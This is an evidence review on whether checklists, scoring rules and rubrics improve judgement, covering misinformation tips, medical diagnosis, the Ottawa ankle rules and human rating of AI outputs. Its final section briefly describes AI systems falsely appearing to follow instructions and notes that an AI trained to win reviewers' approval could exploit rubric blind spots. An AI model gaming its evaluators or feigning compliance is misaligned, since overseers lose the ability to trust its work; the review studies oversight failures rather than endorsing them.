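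People should rate a fake headline as less reliable, but anyone who becomes more suspicious of everything will do that too. In the reanalysis of this experiment, discrimination, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, rose by 0.09 standard deviations among players and 0.05 in the control group, and neither change was significant. Suspicion rose by 0.47 standard deviations among players and 0.12 in the control group. The players therefore grew more confident and more suspicious without clearly becoming better at discrimination. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest improvement. It also cannot show whether players became overconfident, because a rating on a reliability scale is not right or wrong in the way a verdict is.

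The other experiments reveal little about confidence. Guess and colleagues asked people how accurate each headline was, and Seabrooke and colleagues asked how reliable each headline was, but neither team asked how sure people were of their answers. Altay and colleagues' main results concern belief, sharing and trust in the media. We therefore can't tell from these results whether tips widen the gap between confidence and accuracy, or whether lateral reading makes people surer of their mistakes when a search misleads them.

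Rating scales can also make a change in confidence look like a change in suspicion. A reader who rates a true headline "somewhat accurate" is right, but her answer counts as further from the truth on a four-point scale than "very accurate" would. Pfänder and Altay found that readers leaned towards doubt by 0.51 standard deviations in studies with four-point scales and by about 0.22 in studies with yes-or-no questions. They conclude that this leaning comes partly from wrong verdicts and partly from lower confidence in right ones. If tips moved readers from "very accurate" to "somewhat accurate" on true headlines, average ratings would fall as if readers had begun rejecting true news, even if no verdict changed.

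## Do diagnostic checklists and scoring rules reduce doctors' errors?

Some diagnostic checklists and scoring rules reduce doctors' errors. A list of possible diagnoses helps when it includes the right one, and a list of things to examine helps when the doctor can still examine them. General reminders to think again have rarely reduced errors. Scoring rules, which turn a few observations into a decision, have the best record, because researchers fit them to data and then test them on new patients. Lists of diagnoses can also create false confidence. In one experiment, they raised medical students' confidence by about the same amount whether or not they included the right diagnosis.

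### Seventeen diagnoses for a breathless patient

In that experiment, by Kämmer and colleagues, ninety medical students in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated patients. The same actor played all six in 30-second videos of a man short of breath. For each patient, students could order any of 30 tests, such as a chest X-ray or a recording of the heart, before typing in a diagnosis and rating their confidence in it from 10 to 100.

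The researchers randomly assigned 30 students to a control group that gave only a final diagnosis. Another 31 had to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them. The remaining 29 got the same instruction, an alphabetical list of 17 diagnoses, and a warning that the right answer might not be on the list. The list included the right diagnosis for three of their six patients.

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap | Time per case |
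|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 49% | 59 | +10 | 2 min 59 s |
| Instruction to write down alternatives | 53% | 65 | +12 | 3 min 28 s |
| List with the right answer | 75% | 73 | −2 | 3 min 52 s |
| List without the right answer | 43% | 68 | +25 | 4 min 20 s |

(The gaps treat a rating of 70 as a 70% chance of being right, although the scale ran only from "least" to "highest" confidence.)

The rise to 75% is far too large to be due to chance, but the fall to 43% may well be. After adjusting for case difficulty, Kämmer and colleagues estimated the fall at three points, with a plausible range from a loss of 15 points to a gain of nine.

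Both increases in confidence over the control group were significant, and each was about ten points after the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of the case and whether the diagnosis was right. So students with a list were more confident even when they were no more likely to be right.

Kahneman and Tversky's account of confidence suggested that a list of rival diagnoses would make a doctor less confident, since it gives her more answers to compare with her own. Perhaps the students found most of the rivals easy to dismiss and felt they were making progress. Students with lists had no more evidence about the patient, as every group ordered between 22 and 24 tests on average. They spent longer on each case, especially when the list omitted the correct diagnosis. Kämmer and colleagues also point to research showing that people generally become more confident when they receive advice.

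The students' notes show that the list helped them think of the right diagnosis but did little to help them choose it once they had. Without the list, students who wrote down their alternatives included the right diagnosis in 69% of cases and chose it in 53%. When the list contained the answer, they wrote it down in 89% of cases and chose it in 75%. In both groups, students thought of the right diagnosis but chose another in roughly 15% of cases.

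Confidence was a poor guide to which diagnoses needed checking. Students in the control group were 11 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. For students whose list contained the answer, the gap was only three points. The difference between the groups was not significant, and the three-point figure comes from 17 students, because the calculation could include only those who got at least one case right and one wrong.

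### How complete does a list have to be?

A hospital does not know whether the next patient's disease will be on such a list, but it can estimate the list's coverage from past patients. It can then use the students' averages to estimate roughly how much coverage the list needs. Kämmer and colleagues did not make this calculation.

If the list covers a share p of cases, expected accuracy is 75p + 43(1 − p) per cent, which equals the control group's 49% when p is about 19% (6/32). The expected overconfidence gap is −2.2p + 25.3(1 − p) points, which equals the control group's 10.1 points when p is about 55%.

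| Coverage | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 49% | 59 | +10 |
| 0% | 43% | 68 | +25 |
| 19% | 49% | 69 | +20 |
| 50% | 59% | 71 | +12 |
| 55% | 61% | 71 | +10 |
| 80% | 69% | 72 | +3 |
| 100% | 75% | 73 | −2 |

When coverage is between 19% and 55%, the list makes its users both more accurate and more overconfident. Coverage in the experiment was 50%. Whether such a list is worth having depends on how diagnoses are reviewed. If the first diagnosis is final, the hospital gains from fewer errors. But if a senior doctor reviews only the cases that juniors feel unsure about, more of the remaining errors may go unreviewed.

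The calculation assumes that the averages from six cases of breathlessness apply elsewhere, and that the cases on the list are as hard as the cases missing from it. The experiment ensured they were equally hard by swapping the two versions of the list, but real lists tend to leave out rare diseases, which doctors also find harder to diagnose. The calculation also assumes that people use a list the same way however complete it is. A doctor who has found the answer on her list fifty times in a row may stop looking beyond it, so each omission could do more harm on a more complete list.

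The break-even points are also uncertain because the harm from an incomplete list is uncertain. If a list that omits the correct diagnosis doesn't reduce accuracy at all, any coverage above zero improves average accuracy. But the overconfidence gap would still shrink only above about 43% coverage, because confidence rises whether or not the list includes the correct diagnosis.

Software can draw up a separate list of possible diagnoses for each patient, which should make the list more likely to include the right one. In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (2025), a specialised diagnostic program listed the right diagnosis in 56% of 36 cases when it had no laboratory results, and two general language models did so in 42% and 39%. Newer models may do better. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, doctors' own lists improved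 with help from a medical language model.

However, the largest recent trial of computer-made lists found no benefit. In *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025) tested the program Isabel Pro in four Swiss emergency departments. The patients had abdominal pain, fever, fainting or vague complaints such as general weakness, according to *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine*, and the researchers followed them for 14 days to see whether the diagnosis proved correct.

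Swissinfo reports that the trial had about 1,200 patients and that 18% in each group had problems with the quality of their diagnosis. With two groups of that size, the margin of error on the difference is at least four percentage points, so a small benefit or harm remains possible. But a jump like the one from 49% to 75% would have been obvious. Emergency doctors have more experience than fourth-year students and may already think of most of the diagnoses a program suggests.

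### Medical content or a reminder to think again

AHRQ divides diagnostic checklists into two kinds. Content lists supply medical knowledge, such as possible diagnoses or the parts of a test result to inspect. Process lists ask doctors to reconsider their reasoning and watch for bias. These take less work to develop, since the same list can be used for different symptoms, such as a headache or a rash.

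Most studies of process lists have found no significant effect on accuracy. Kämmer's instruction to write down alternatives, a simple process list, raised accuracy by only four points, which could be chance. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) randomly assigned doctors to work through a case with or without the memory aid SLOW. SLOW did not make the doctors more accurate, but they believed it worked, so a hospital that relied on their opinion would have kept it.

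Shimizu and colleagues compared the two kinds of checklist in a 2013 experiment that AHRQ summarises. Medical students named the three most likely diagnoses for written cases, first without a checklist and then with each one in turn. One checklist listed possible diagnoses for the patient's complaint, and the other had general items such as "Did I obtain a complete medical history?" One group used the general checklist first, and the other used it second. On difficult cases, the list of diagnoses improved accuracy but the general checklist did not. On easy cases, the students did worse with the list of diagnoses than with their first impressions.

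Kämmer's students benefited on easy cases as well as hard ones, so the harm Shimizu found is not inevitable. That harm still suggests using a list only when the doctor is unsure, but this would work only if doctors knew which of their diagnoses were doubtful.

Content lists can also help experts. Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer (2013), in *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions*, tested 15 cardiology fellows who had 8 to 11 years of experience reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity. The fellows first read 12 difficult ECGs in their usual way. They then rechecked six without help and the other six with a list of five steps, such as calculating the heart rate and looking for signs of poor blood supply.

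| | Rechecked without the list | Rechecked with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that improved | 8 of 89 | 19 of 89 |
| Readings that got worse | 7 of 89 | 4 of 89 |
| Net share of errors corrected | 2% | 19% |
| Time spent rechecking | 35 s | 63 s |

Rechecking without the list barely reduced errors, because the fellows introduced nearly as many as they removed. They already knew all five steps, and said they used something like a checklist for two-thirds of their ECGs in ordinary work. The list therefore probably caught slips, as checklists do for pilots. The comparison is imperfect because the fellows always rechecked without the list first, and the two sets of tracings were different. In *Finding and fixing mistakes* (2014), a later study of clinicians at several levels, everyone could correct errors with an ECG checklist, but novices gained most.

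A checklist may be of little use if doctors can't carry out its steps. In *Do you have to re-examine to reconsider your diagnosis?* (Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues, 2013), 191 trainee doctors examined a simulator that imitated a patient with a heart condition, made a diagnosis, and then reviewed it with a checklist. A randomly chosen half could re-examine the simulator during the review. In that half, ten trainees switched to the right diagnosis and one to a wrong one. In the other half, who had to rely on memory, two switched to the right diagnosis and two to a wrong one.

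Trainees' confidence changed sensibly in this study, rising slightly among those who could re-examine the simulator and falling slightly among those who could not. The Berlin students, by contrast, became more confident without gathering extra evidence. One possible reason is that a checklist of findings shows a doctor which ones she never recorded, while a list of diagnoses does not.

Not every ECG study has found that checklists reduce errors. Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019), in *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*, randomly assigned 40 first-year trainees and 21 cardiology fellows to a process list, a content list or no list. Half of the 20 tracings came with features designed to mislead, and participants made many more errors on those. Neither list significantly reduced errors, and the process list did not help even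 on the tracings designed to trigger the biases it warned about. With only 61 people split between three groups, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, and the researchers thought checklists might still help novices.

The evidence points to a small gain in accuracy. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and Gunput, 2022) pooled 26 studies and estimated that tools to support doctors' reasoning can improve accuracy slightly. AHRQ considers content checklists more promising than process checklists but calls the evidence thin. Process checklists are still popular. *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a 2026 review, describes one called TWED, which prompts doctors to consider threats to the patient, what else could be wrong, the evidence, and influences on their own judgement.

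### Reflection with more structure

Deliberate reflection takes more work than following a reminder. Doctors have to write down the evidence for and against their diagnosis, name alternatives, and do the same for each one before choosing.

Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, tested deliberate reflection with 61 final-year medical students in Brazil and 12 photographs of skin conditions. Every student gave a diagnosis within 30 seconds. Over the next three and a half minutes, 33 students reflected on the picture and compared their diagnosis with two alternatives, while the other 28 looked for medical terms in a word puzzle. All the students then gave a final diagnosis and rated their confidence in it.

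A fair estimate of the benefit of reflection is about six percentage points. The reflection group's accuracy rose from 46.0% before the exercise to 49.7% on the final diagnoses, while the puzzle group's fell from 40.5% to 38.4%. The gap between the final scores overstates the benefit because the reflection group started ahead. The researchers had assigned whole teaching groups to one exercise or the other in turn, which may explain that head start.

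Confidence was similar with reflection (64%) and without it (59%). The overconfidence gap was 15 points with reflection and 20 without, which was also not a significant difference. Costa Filho and colleagues had expected a larger effect because reflection makes people look for evidence against their own answer.

The gap differed between easy and hard pictures. On the six hardest, the reflection group was right 23% of the time and 59% confident, and the puzzle group was right 17% of the time and 52% confident. Both were overconfident by more than 35 points. Reflection didn't reduce overconfidence on these pictures, where students most needed a warning, probably because students who had never learned to recognise a condition couldn't think of the evidence against their answer. The researchers picked the hardest pictures using these same students' results, which exaggerates the gap somewhat.

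So a procedure list can improve accuracy without adding information, as long as it makes people weigh each alternative against the evidence. Kämmer's students only had to name and rank their alternatives.

### Criteria for mental disorders

Psychiatric manuals define a disorder by a set of criteria and the number a patient must meet. In *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists*, researchers sent 475 German psychotherapists descriptions of three patients, one with severe depression, one with an anxiety disorder and one with borderline personality disorder. Therapists in the checklist group first chose a diagnosis, which opened a checklist of its criteria. They then marked whether the description mentioned each symptom and decided whether the patient met the criteria.

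Therapists without checklists were much more likely to add a second disorder that the patient did not have. Their odds of doing this rather than giving only the right diagnosis were 2.6 times those of therapists with checklists for the depressed patient, and about five times for the other two patients. But the checklists also led therapists to dismiss real depression. With the checklist, the odds of finding no disorder in the depressed patient rather than making the right diagnosis were about 20 times as high, though the true figure could be anywhere from five to 100. The researchers suggest that therapists who doubted a single symptom became cautious and made no diagnosis.

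Even so, therapists with checklists were roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations more confident about all three patients, including the depressed one. Checking a patient against official criteria seems to reassure people whether or not the patient meets them.

As the researchers acknowledge, they took the checklists from the same manual that determined which diagnoses counted as correct, so part of the gain in accuracy is closer agreement with that manual. Many therapists also abandoned the survey. The two groups then differed in age and experience, and the researchers had to correct for this statistically.

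### A rule for injured ankles

Unlike a checklist, a scoring rule also specifies how to combine the observations. Researchers choose which observations to include, how much weight to give each one and where to set the cut-off, using data on patients whose true condition they know.

The Ottawa ankle rules are a well-known example. Most people who come to hospital with a twisted ankle have no fracture, but doctors used to X-ray nearly all of them. In *A study to develop clinical decision rules for the use of radiography in acute ankle injuries*, Stiell, Greenberg and colleagues (1992) had emergency doctors record 32 findings for each of 750 patients. A second doctor examined some of the patients so that the team could discard findings on which doctors disagreed. The team then searched for the smallest combination of findings that identified every important fracture.

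After a later refinement, the rule for the ankle says that a patient with pain near the malleoli, the bony knobs on either side of the ankle, needs an X-ray if any of these is true:

- pressing on the back edge or tip of the outer malleolus hurts;
- pressing on the back edge or tip of the inner malleolus hurts;
- the patient could not take four steps either just after the injury or at the hospital.

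In the original data, the rule caught all 70 fractures among 689 patients who had ankle X-rays, a sensitivity (or hit rate) of 100%. Its specificity, the share of unbroken ankles it correctly cleared, was 40%, so the false-alarm rate was 60%. It would have spared 36% of the patients an X-ray.

With the usual correction for a perfect score, these figures give a d′ of about 2.2 and a c of about −1.35, which means the rule discriminates well and has an extremely low threshold for flagging. Such a low threshold would overwhelm a reviewer of chatbot drafts with false alarms, but the researchers wanted it because an unnecessary X-ray does far less harm than a missed fracture.

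A rule nearly always performs best on the data that produced it, so the decisive test is how it does on new patients. In a second study, published in 1993, Stiell's team applied the refined rule to 453 more people, and it caught all 50 fractures near the malleoli. *Accuracy of Ottawa ankle rules to exclude fractures of the ankle and mid-foot*, published by Bachmann and colleagues in 2003, pooled 27 studies from many hospitals and found that a negative result was 8% as common in patients with a broken ankle as in patients without one. If 15% of patients have a fracture, a negative result lowers a patient's chance of having one to about 1.4%.

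A doctor who uses the rule can base her confidence on that figure, which shows how often a negative result was wrong in thousands of earlier patients. She doesn't have to judge how thorough she has been. A list of 17 diagnoses doesn't come with a measured error rate like this.

The rule also led doctors to order fewer X-rays. When Stiell's team introduced it at one hospital, ankle X-rays fell by 28%, while at a comparison hospital they rose by 2%. However, the rule only helps doctors decide who needs an X-ray. They cannot use it to tell a torn ligament from a bruise, and many complaints have no tested rule.

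### Formulas against experts

The ankle rule is part of a long-running dispute over whether formulas predict better than experts. The psychologist Paul Meehl started it in 1954 with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a patient would respond to treatment or a prisoner would reoffend. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

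*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) again compared experts with formulas, using 136 studies of health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly more accurate in 63 studies, the experts were in eight, and the other 65 were close to a tie. Experience made little difference, and experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person. Grove and Meehl found nothing that the eight exceptions had in common, and attributed them to chance and to experts having seen more data than the formula used.

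Scoring formulas typically have a modest advantage over doctors, and they match doctors as often as they beat them. A formula that only matches a specialist is still useful to a hospital, because it costs almost nothing to run and fatigue doesn't affect it.

Robyn Dawes (1979) showed in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* that the formula does not have to be a good one. He compared experts' predictions with those from several ways of weighting the same cues. The figures below are correlations with the true outcome.

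| Task | Experts | Formula that imitates the experts | Equal weights | Weights fitted to data, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling psychosis from neurosis with a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Predicting professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The most surprising result is in the second column, where a formula fitted to the experts' own judgements predicted the outcome better than the experts did, because it applied their policy the same way every time. In the lens model, consistency (R_s) rose to 1 while knowledge of the cues (G) stayed the same.

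Putting the cues on a common scale and adding them up with equal weights did better still, and beat the experts at both tasks. Fitted weights were best for the diagnosis, where the researchers had data on 861 patients. They were worse than equal weights for the roughly one hundred students, because weights estimated from so few cases pick up chance patterns. An organisation with few confirmed cases may therefore do better to count ticks than to fit a weight to each item.

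Dawes still saw a need for experts. He thought they were good at knowing which cues to look for and at observing them, but poor at combining them. The ankle rule divides the work this way, since a doctor presses on the bone and a fixed rule determines the conclusion.

### When doctors override a rule

Meehl gave the best-known argument for overriding a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula, because it doesn't account for such rare events.

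People see exceptions to statistical rules too often. *Clinical versus actuarial judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes an experiment by Leli and Filskov in which clinicians used intelligence test results to identify patients with progressive brain disease. A statistical rule was right about 83% of new cases, while inexperienced clinicians were right about 63% and experienced ones about 58%. When other clinicians saw the rule's result before making their own judgment, the inexperienced ones were right about 68% and the experienced ones about 75%. The rule helped them, but both groups would have been more accurate if they had always followed it.

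For a yes-or-no diagnosis, overriding a rule improves accuracy only if the doctor is right in more than half of the cases where she disagrees with it. That is difficult when the rule is usually right. Overconfidence is then harmful, because a doctor who feels sure of her own view is more likely to reject the rule's. If a candidate list makes her ten points more confident but no more accurate, she may override a good rule more often, though none of these experiments gave anyone both a list and a rule.

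One remedy is to decide on the exceptions in advance. Under the ankle rule's instructions, doctors should use their own judgement if the patient is drunk, has another injury painful enough to mask the ankle pain, or has lost feeling in the legs. Each of these makes the doctor's observations unreliable. For example, a patient who cannot feel his ankle won't flinch when the doctor presses on it.

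## Do rubrics help people judge AI outputs?

Rubrics probably help people judge AI outputs when they contain the right criteria, but nobody seems to have run a trial to measure how much. In the closest experiment, two people picked the better of two AI answers 92% of the time with criteria written by experts, but only 61% of the time with criteria written by an AI. Shared checklists can also make raters agree more, though agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Experiments on AI assistance suggest that seeing evidence can make raters more accurate, while seeing an AI's verdict leads them to repeat its mistakes. Few of these studies measured confidence, and in one that did, confidence rose even when accuracy did not.

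### The closest thing to a direct trial

A direct test of rubrics would give one to a random half of the raters, then score all the raters against known answers. No such trial appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026, either for chatbot answers or for reviews of AI-written code.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came closest to answering this question in *RubricBench*. They selected 1,147 difficult pairs of AI answers from existing datasets in which people had already chosen the better answer. In many pairs, the worse answer looked better because it was much longer, more neatly formatted or more confident in tone. For each request, experts who had not seen the answers wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no questions.

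Two experienced annotators then judged 100 of the pairs, using either the experts' rubrics or ones written by Google's AI model Gemini. Gemini judged the same pairs with both kinds of rubric.

| Share of verdicts that were right | Experts' rubrics | Gemini's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The 31-point difference between people's scores with the two kinds of rubric is too large to be chance. But they never judged without a rubric, so Gemini's rubrics may have helped them slightly, made no difference or done harm. The experts' rubrics were unusually good. Two people drafted each one separately, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts and removed anything subjective or inessential. A rubric that one manager writes in an afternoon may not work as well.

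Seven AI judges were right 39% to 57% of the time without a rubric, 47% to 60% with rubrics they wrote themselves, and 73% to 85% with the experts' rubrics. Some scored below 50% without a rubric, probably because Zhang and colleagues had picked pairs in which the worse answer looked attractive. People may also fall for such answers, but Zhang and colleagues did not test people without a rubric. In a random sample of answers, there would be fewer such mistakes for a rubric to prevent.

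The generated rubrics failed mainly because they contained the wrong criteria. Zhang and colleagues tested five methods of generating rubrics. The generated rubrics included 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria, and more than half of their items matched none of those criteria. For example, one user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. Under the experts' rubric, an answer had to point out that the rate was missing and ask for it. The generated rubric covered the arithmetic instead, so it favoured an answer that assumed a rate of 3% over one that asked for the real rate.

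The arithmetic rubric doesn't cover the error, so a reviewer who applies it carefully will approve the wrong answer, and may feel more certain because the sums are correct. Kämmer's medical students similarly gained nothing from a list of diagnoses that left out the right one.

Results for AI judges also vary by model. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists brought two models' ratings closer to human ratings and moved a third's further away.

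Some qualities are hard to turn into a checklist item. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists wrote rubrics for AI-written research papers before seeing any of the papers. An automated judge using these rubrics agreed with experts on all 41 verdicts about whether a paper had followed its assigned direction. But one expert complained that the papers did not guide readers through their findings, which no item could capture well. Another objected that a paper summarised earlier work without showing how it had motivated the new research. Two items addressed that point, but deciding whether a paper builds on earlier work or merely cites it still requires judging the quality of an argument. Bray's advice to look for accessories that make no sense also relied on the judgement of the person following it.

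### Why agreement can mislead

Many studies of rubrics measure agreement between raters, because measuring agreement doesn't require known answers. In *TICKing All the Boxes*, Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2024) had a language model write a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each request. When human raters scored AI answers with these checklists, their agreement rose from 0.194 to 0.256, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

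That is a small rise, and it does not show that the raters became more accurate, because raters who check the same things will tend to agree whether or not those things matter. Zhang and colleagues tested Cook's method along with four others and found that its checklists included only 26% of the experts' criteria, and that 74% of the checklist items matched none of those criteria.

Raters may also agree because the same adviser has influenced them all. In *Soda-Eval* (2024), annotators rated replies in a conversation, then could revise their ratings after seeing a list of problems that an AI had detected. The revised ratings were closer to the AI's own, and overall agreement improved. If the AI had overlooked a problem, its list could have led all the annotators to make the same mistake.

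Organisations often ask several people to judge each item and accept the majority verdict. This works well when the raters make separate mistakes. Suppose five reviewers each judge 70% of drafts correctly and their errors are independent. The chance that at least three of them are right is

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 84%.

Now suppose the reviewers share a rubric that misses the fault in a fifth of the drafts. Each reviewer judges only 10% of those drafts correctly and 85% of the rest, so their average accuracy is still 70%.

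| | Independent errors | Errors concentrated where the rubric fails |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer is right | 70% | 70% |
| Two reviewers agree | 58% | 76% |
| The majority of five is right | 84% | 78% |
| The majority is right, with very many reviewers | nearly 100% | 80% |
| Unanimous verdicts of five that are wrong | 1% | 25% |

The reviewers with the shared rubric agree more often, but their majority verdict is less accurate. On the drafts whose faults the rubric misses, the majority is right less than 1% of the time, and all five reviewers are wrong together 59% of the time. A manager who looks only at split votes would never see those unanimous mistakes, and hiring more reviewers would not remove them. An AI trained to win reviewers' approval could produce more drafts with faults the rubric misses.

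In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read the text of AI sessions and judged whether the AI had followed instructions about how to work, followed them only partly, or falsely appeared to follow them. The majority failed to identify any of the 15 responses that had complied. Agreement was also low, at 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers had deliberately made the task difficult, and the transcripts may not have contained enough evidence to tell real compliance from false compliance, a problem that a rubric cannot fix.

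An AI judge can also agree with human raters on one measure and disagree on another. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared AI judges with a human panel on research proposals. Some AI judges gave scores close to the panel's average but failed to rank competing proposals in the panel's order. If the panel's averages are all near 3 out of 5, a judge that always gives a 3 will be close every time but won't help anyone choose between proposals.

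### How far experts agree about research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied AI outputs that have no answer key, in this case AI-written proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field used the same rubric to score 135 proposals from 1 to 5. They rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong, discussed disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

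Four researchers, in two pairs, judged each proposal. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of researchers in the other pair. It excludes comparisons within a pair because those researchers had talked to each other. Choosing at random would give 50% agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
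| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Before the discussion, these experts agreed barely more often than chance, even with a shared rubric. The experiment had no group without the rubric, so it cannot show whether the rubric improved agreement.

Discussion did not raise agreement overall, but the confidence ratings seem to have become more informative. Before discussion, agreement was only a little higher for strong-confidence preferences than for weak-confidence ones, and afterwards the difference was 22 points. Baig and colleagues emphasise a rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, but this compares all preferences before discussion with only strong-confidence preferences afterwards. The 68% is also based on only 65 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 11 points.

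From recordings of the discussions, Baig and colleagues attribute 21% of disagreements to researchers weighting importance, novelty and practicality differently, and 5% to uncertainty about how far a proposal had to answer its question. A rubric with clearer instructions could reduce both. Another 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal, which a conversation can correct. The largest group, 23%, came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. A rubric can tell reviewers to consider that question, but they may still disagree about the answer.

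To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Even for these clear cases, they estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. A stricter comparison, limited to researchers who had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the original researcher's preference 60% of the time.

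More time might have produced more agreement. Researchers in the *TASTE* study had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong post about the study doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

### Two small studies of doctors and radiographers

Two medical studies tested a checklist or prompt on people who were using AI, and compared their verdicts with known diagnoses. Neither found an improvement, though both were very small.

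In *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation*, McLaughlin, McFadden and colleagues (2024) asked 14 radiographers to interpret five X-ray examinations. An AI marked the areas it had focused on. The radiographers interpreted the same examinations again with a checklist covering bones, joints, soft tissue, normal variations and the AI's feedback.

Average accuracy fell from 73% to 67% and average confidence rose from 67% to 68%, calculated from the published results for each person. The fall in accuracy comes from four of the 70 readings and could easily be chance. No control group looked twice without a checklist, so the second look alone might explain any change.

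Average confidence combines two opposite changes. Three radiographers got fewer diagnoses right with the checklist, and all three became less confident. Among the other eleven, whose scores did not change, average confidence rose from 68% to 73%. Six of those eleven became more confident, three became less confident, and two did not change. Nine of the 14 still said the checklist was more useful than the AI.

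McLaughlin and colleagues wanted the checklist to protect users from relying too heavily on AI, but they showed users only examinations that the AI had diagnosed correctly, although it was right on just 57% of the wider set of clinical images. The study therefore couldn't show whether the checklist provided that protection.

In *EduPanel* (2026), twelve experts scored teaching videos on ten criteria, first alone and then with an AI's scores in view. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points to see who noticed. Because all the experts used the same ten criteria in both rounds, this design tests how people handle AI advice, not whether the criteria help.

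In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024), 20 physicians in Japan read 20 written cases, each with a list of ten possible diagnoses from an AI. The list omitted the right diagnosis in half the cases. Ten of the physicians, chosen at random, also had to say whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the list. This simple prompt was meant to stop them from trusting the AI blindly.

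Physicians with the prompt included the right diagnosis among their answers in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the control group. The true effect could plausibly range from a 13 percentage point loss to a 4 point gain.

The physicians' answers to the extra question help to explain why it did not work. When the right diagnosis was missing from the list, they noticed only 36% of the time (the hit rate), and they wrongly thought it was missing in 13% of judgements where it was present (the false-alarm rate). These rates give a d′ of about 0.8, which means the physicians had some ability to tell complete lists from incomplete ones, and a c of about +0.7, which means they were very reluctant to call a list incomplete.

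The prompt may even have increased physicians' trust in the AI. Afterwards, physicians with the prompt typically expected the AI's lists to be 72.5% accurate, while controls typically expected 45%. The actual accuracy was 50%. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that asking people to judge an AI without giving them objective information about its reliability may make them overconfident in it.

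### Evidence helps more than verdicts

The information raters see alongside a question can matter more than an instruction to think about it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in a much larger set of experiments, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity*. All the raters used the same rubric definitions to decide whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate, while the researchers varied the help they got from an AI fact-checker.

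The test contained 1,918 sentences from answers to real users. Three specially trained people had checked each sentence, and their majority verdict was treated as correct. The AI fact-checker split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It ran up to 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave the same verdict.

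In the first experiment, 475 online workers checked sentences without AI help. They were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict of about five people was right 80.6% of the time. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time.

If five people were each 75.1% accurate and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. The raters' majority vote fell well short of that, which suggests that many of them made mistakes on the same sentences. An appendix gives 84.7% for this majority, which is still below 90%. The researchers also counted ties as "inaccurate", which may account for part of the shortfall.

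Jain and colleagues then looked at 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, and the first group's majority verdict was right on 71.3%. Letting people judge these sentences and the AI judge the rest was 89.3% accurate overall, better than either alone.

New groups of about 70 people each then judged these and other low-confidence sentences, with different parts of the AI's output on screen. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences.

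| What raters saw | All sentences | Where the AI's verdict was right | Where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing AI arguments | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

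(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.)

Raters who saw only the evidence became more accurate on sentences the AI had judged correctly and did no worse on those it had misjudged. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts gained more where the AI was right but lost about 16 points where it was wrong, so their overall accuracy was not significantly better than with no help. A verdict shown with a confidence score but no reasoning also misled people when it was wrong. The evidence that a verdict alone did harm was weaker.

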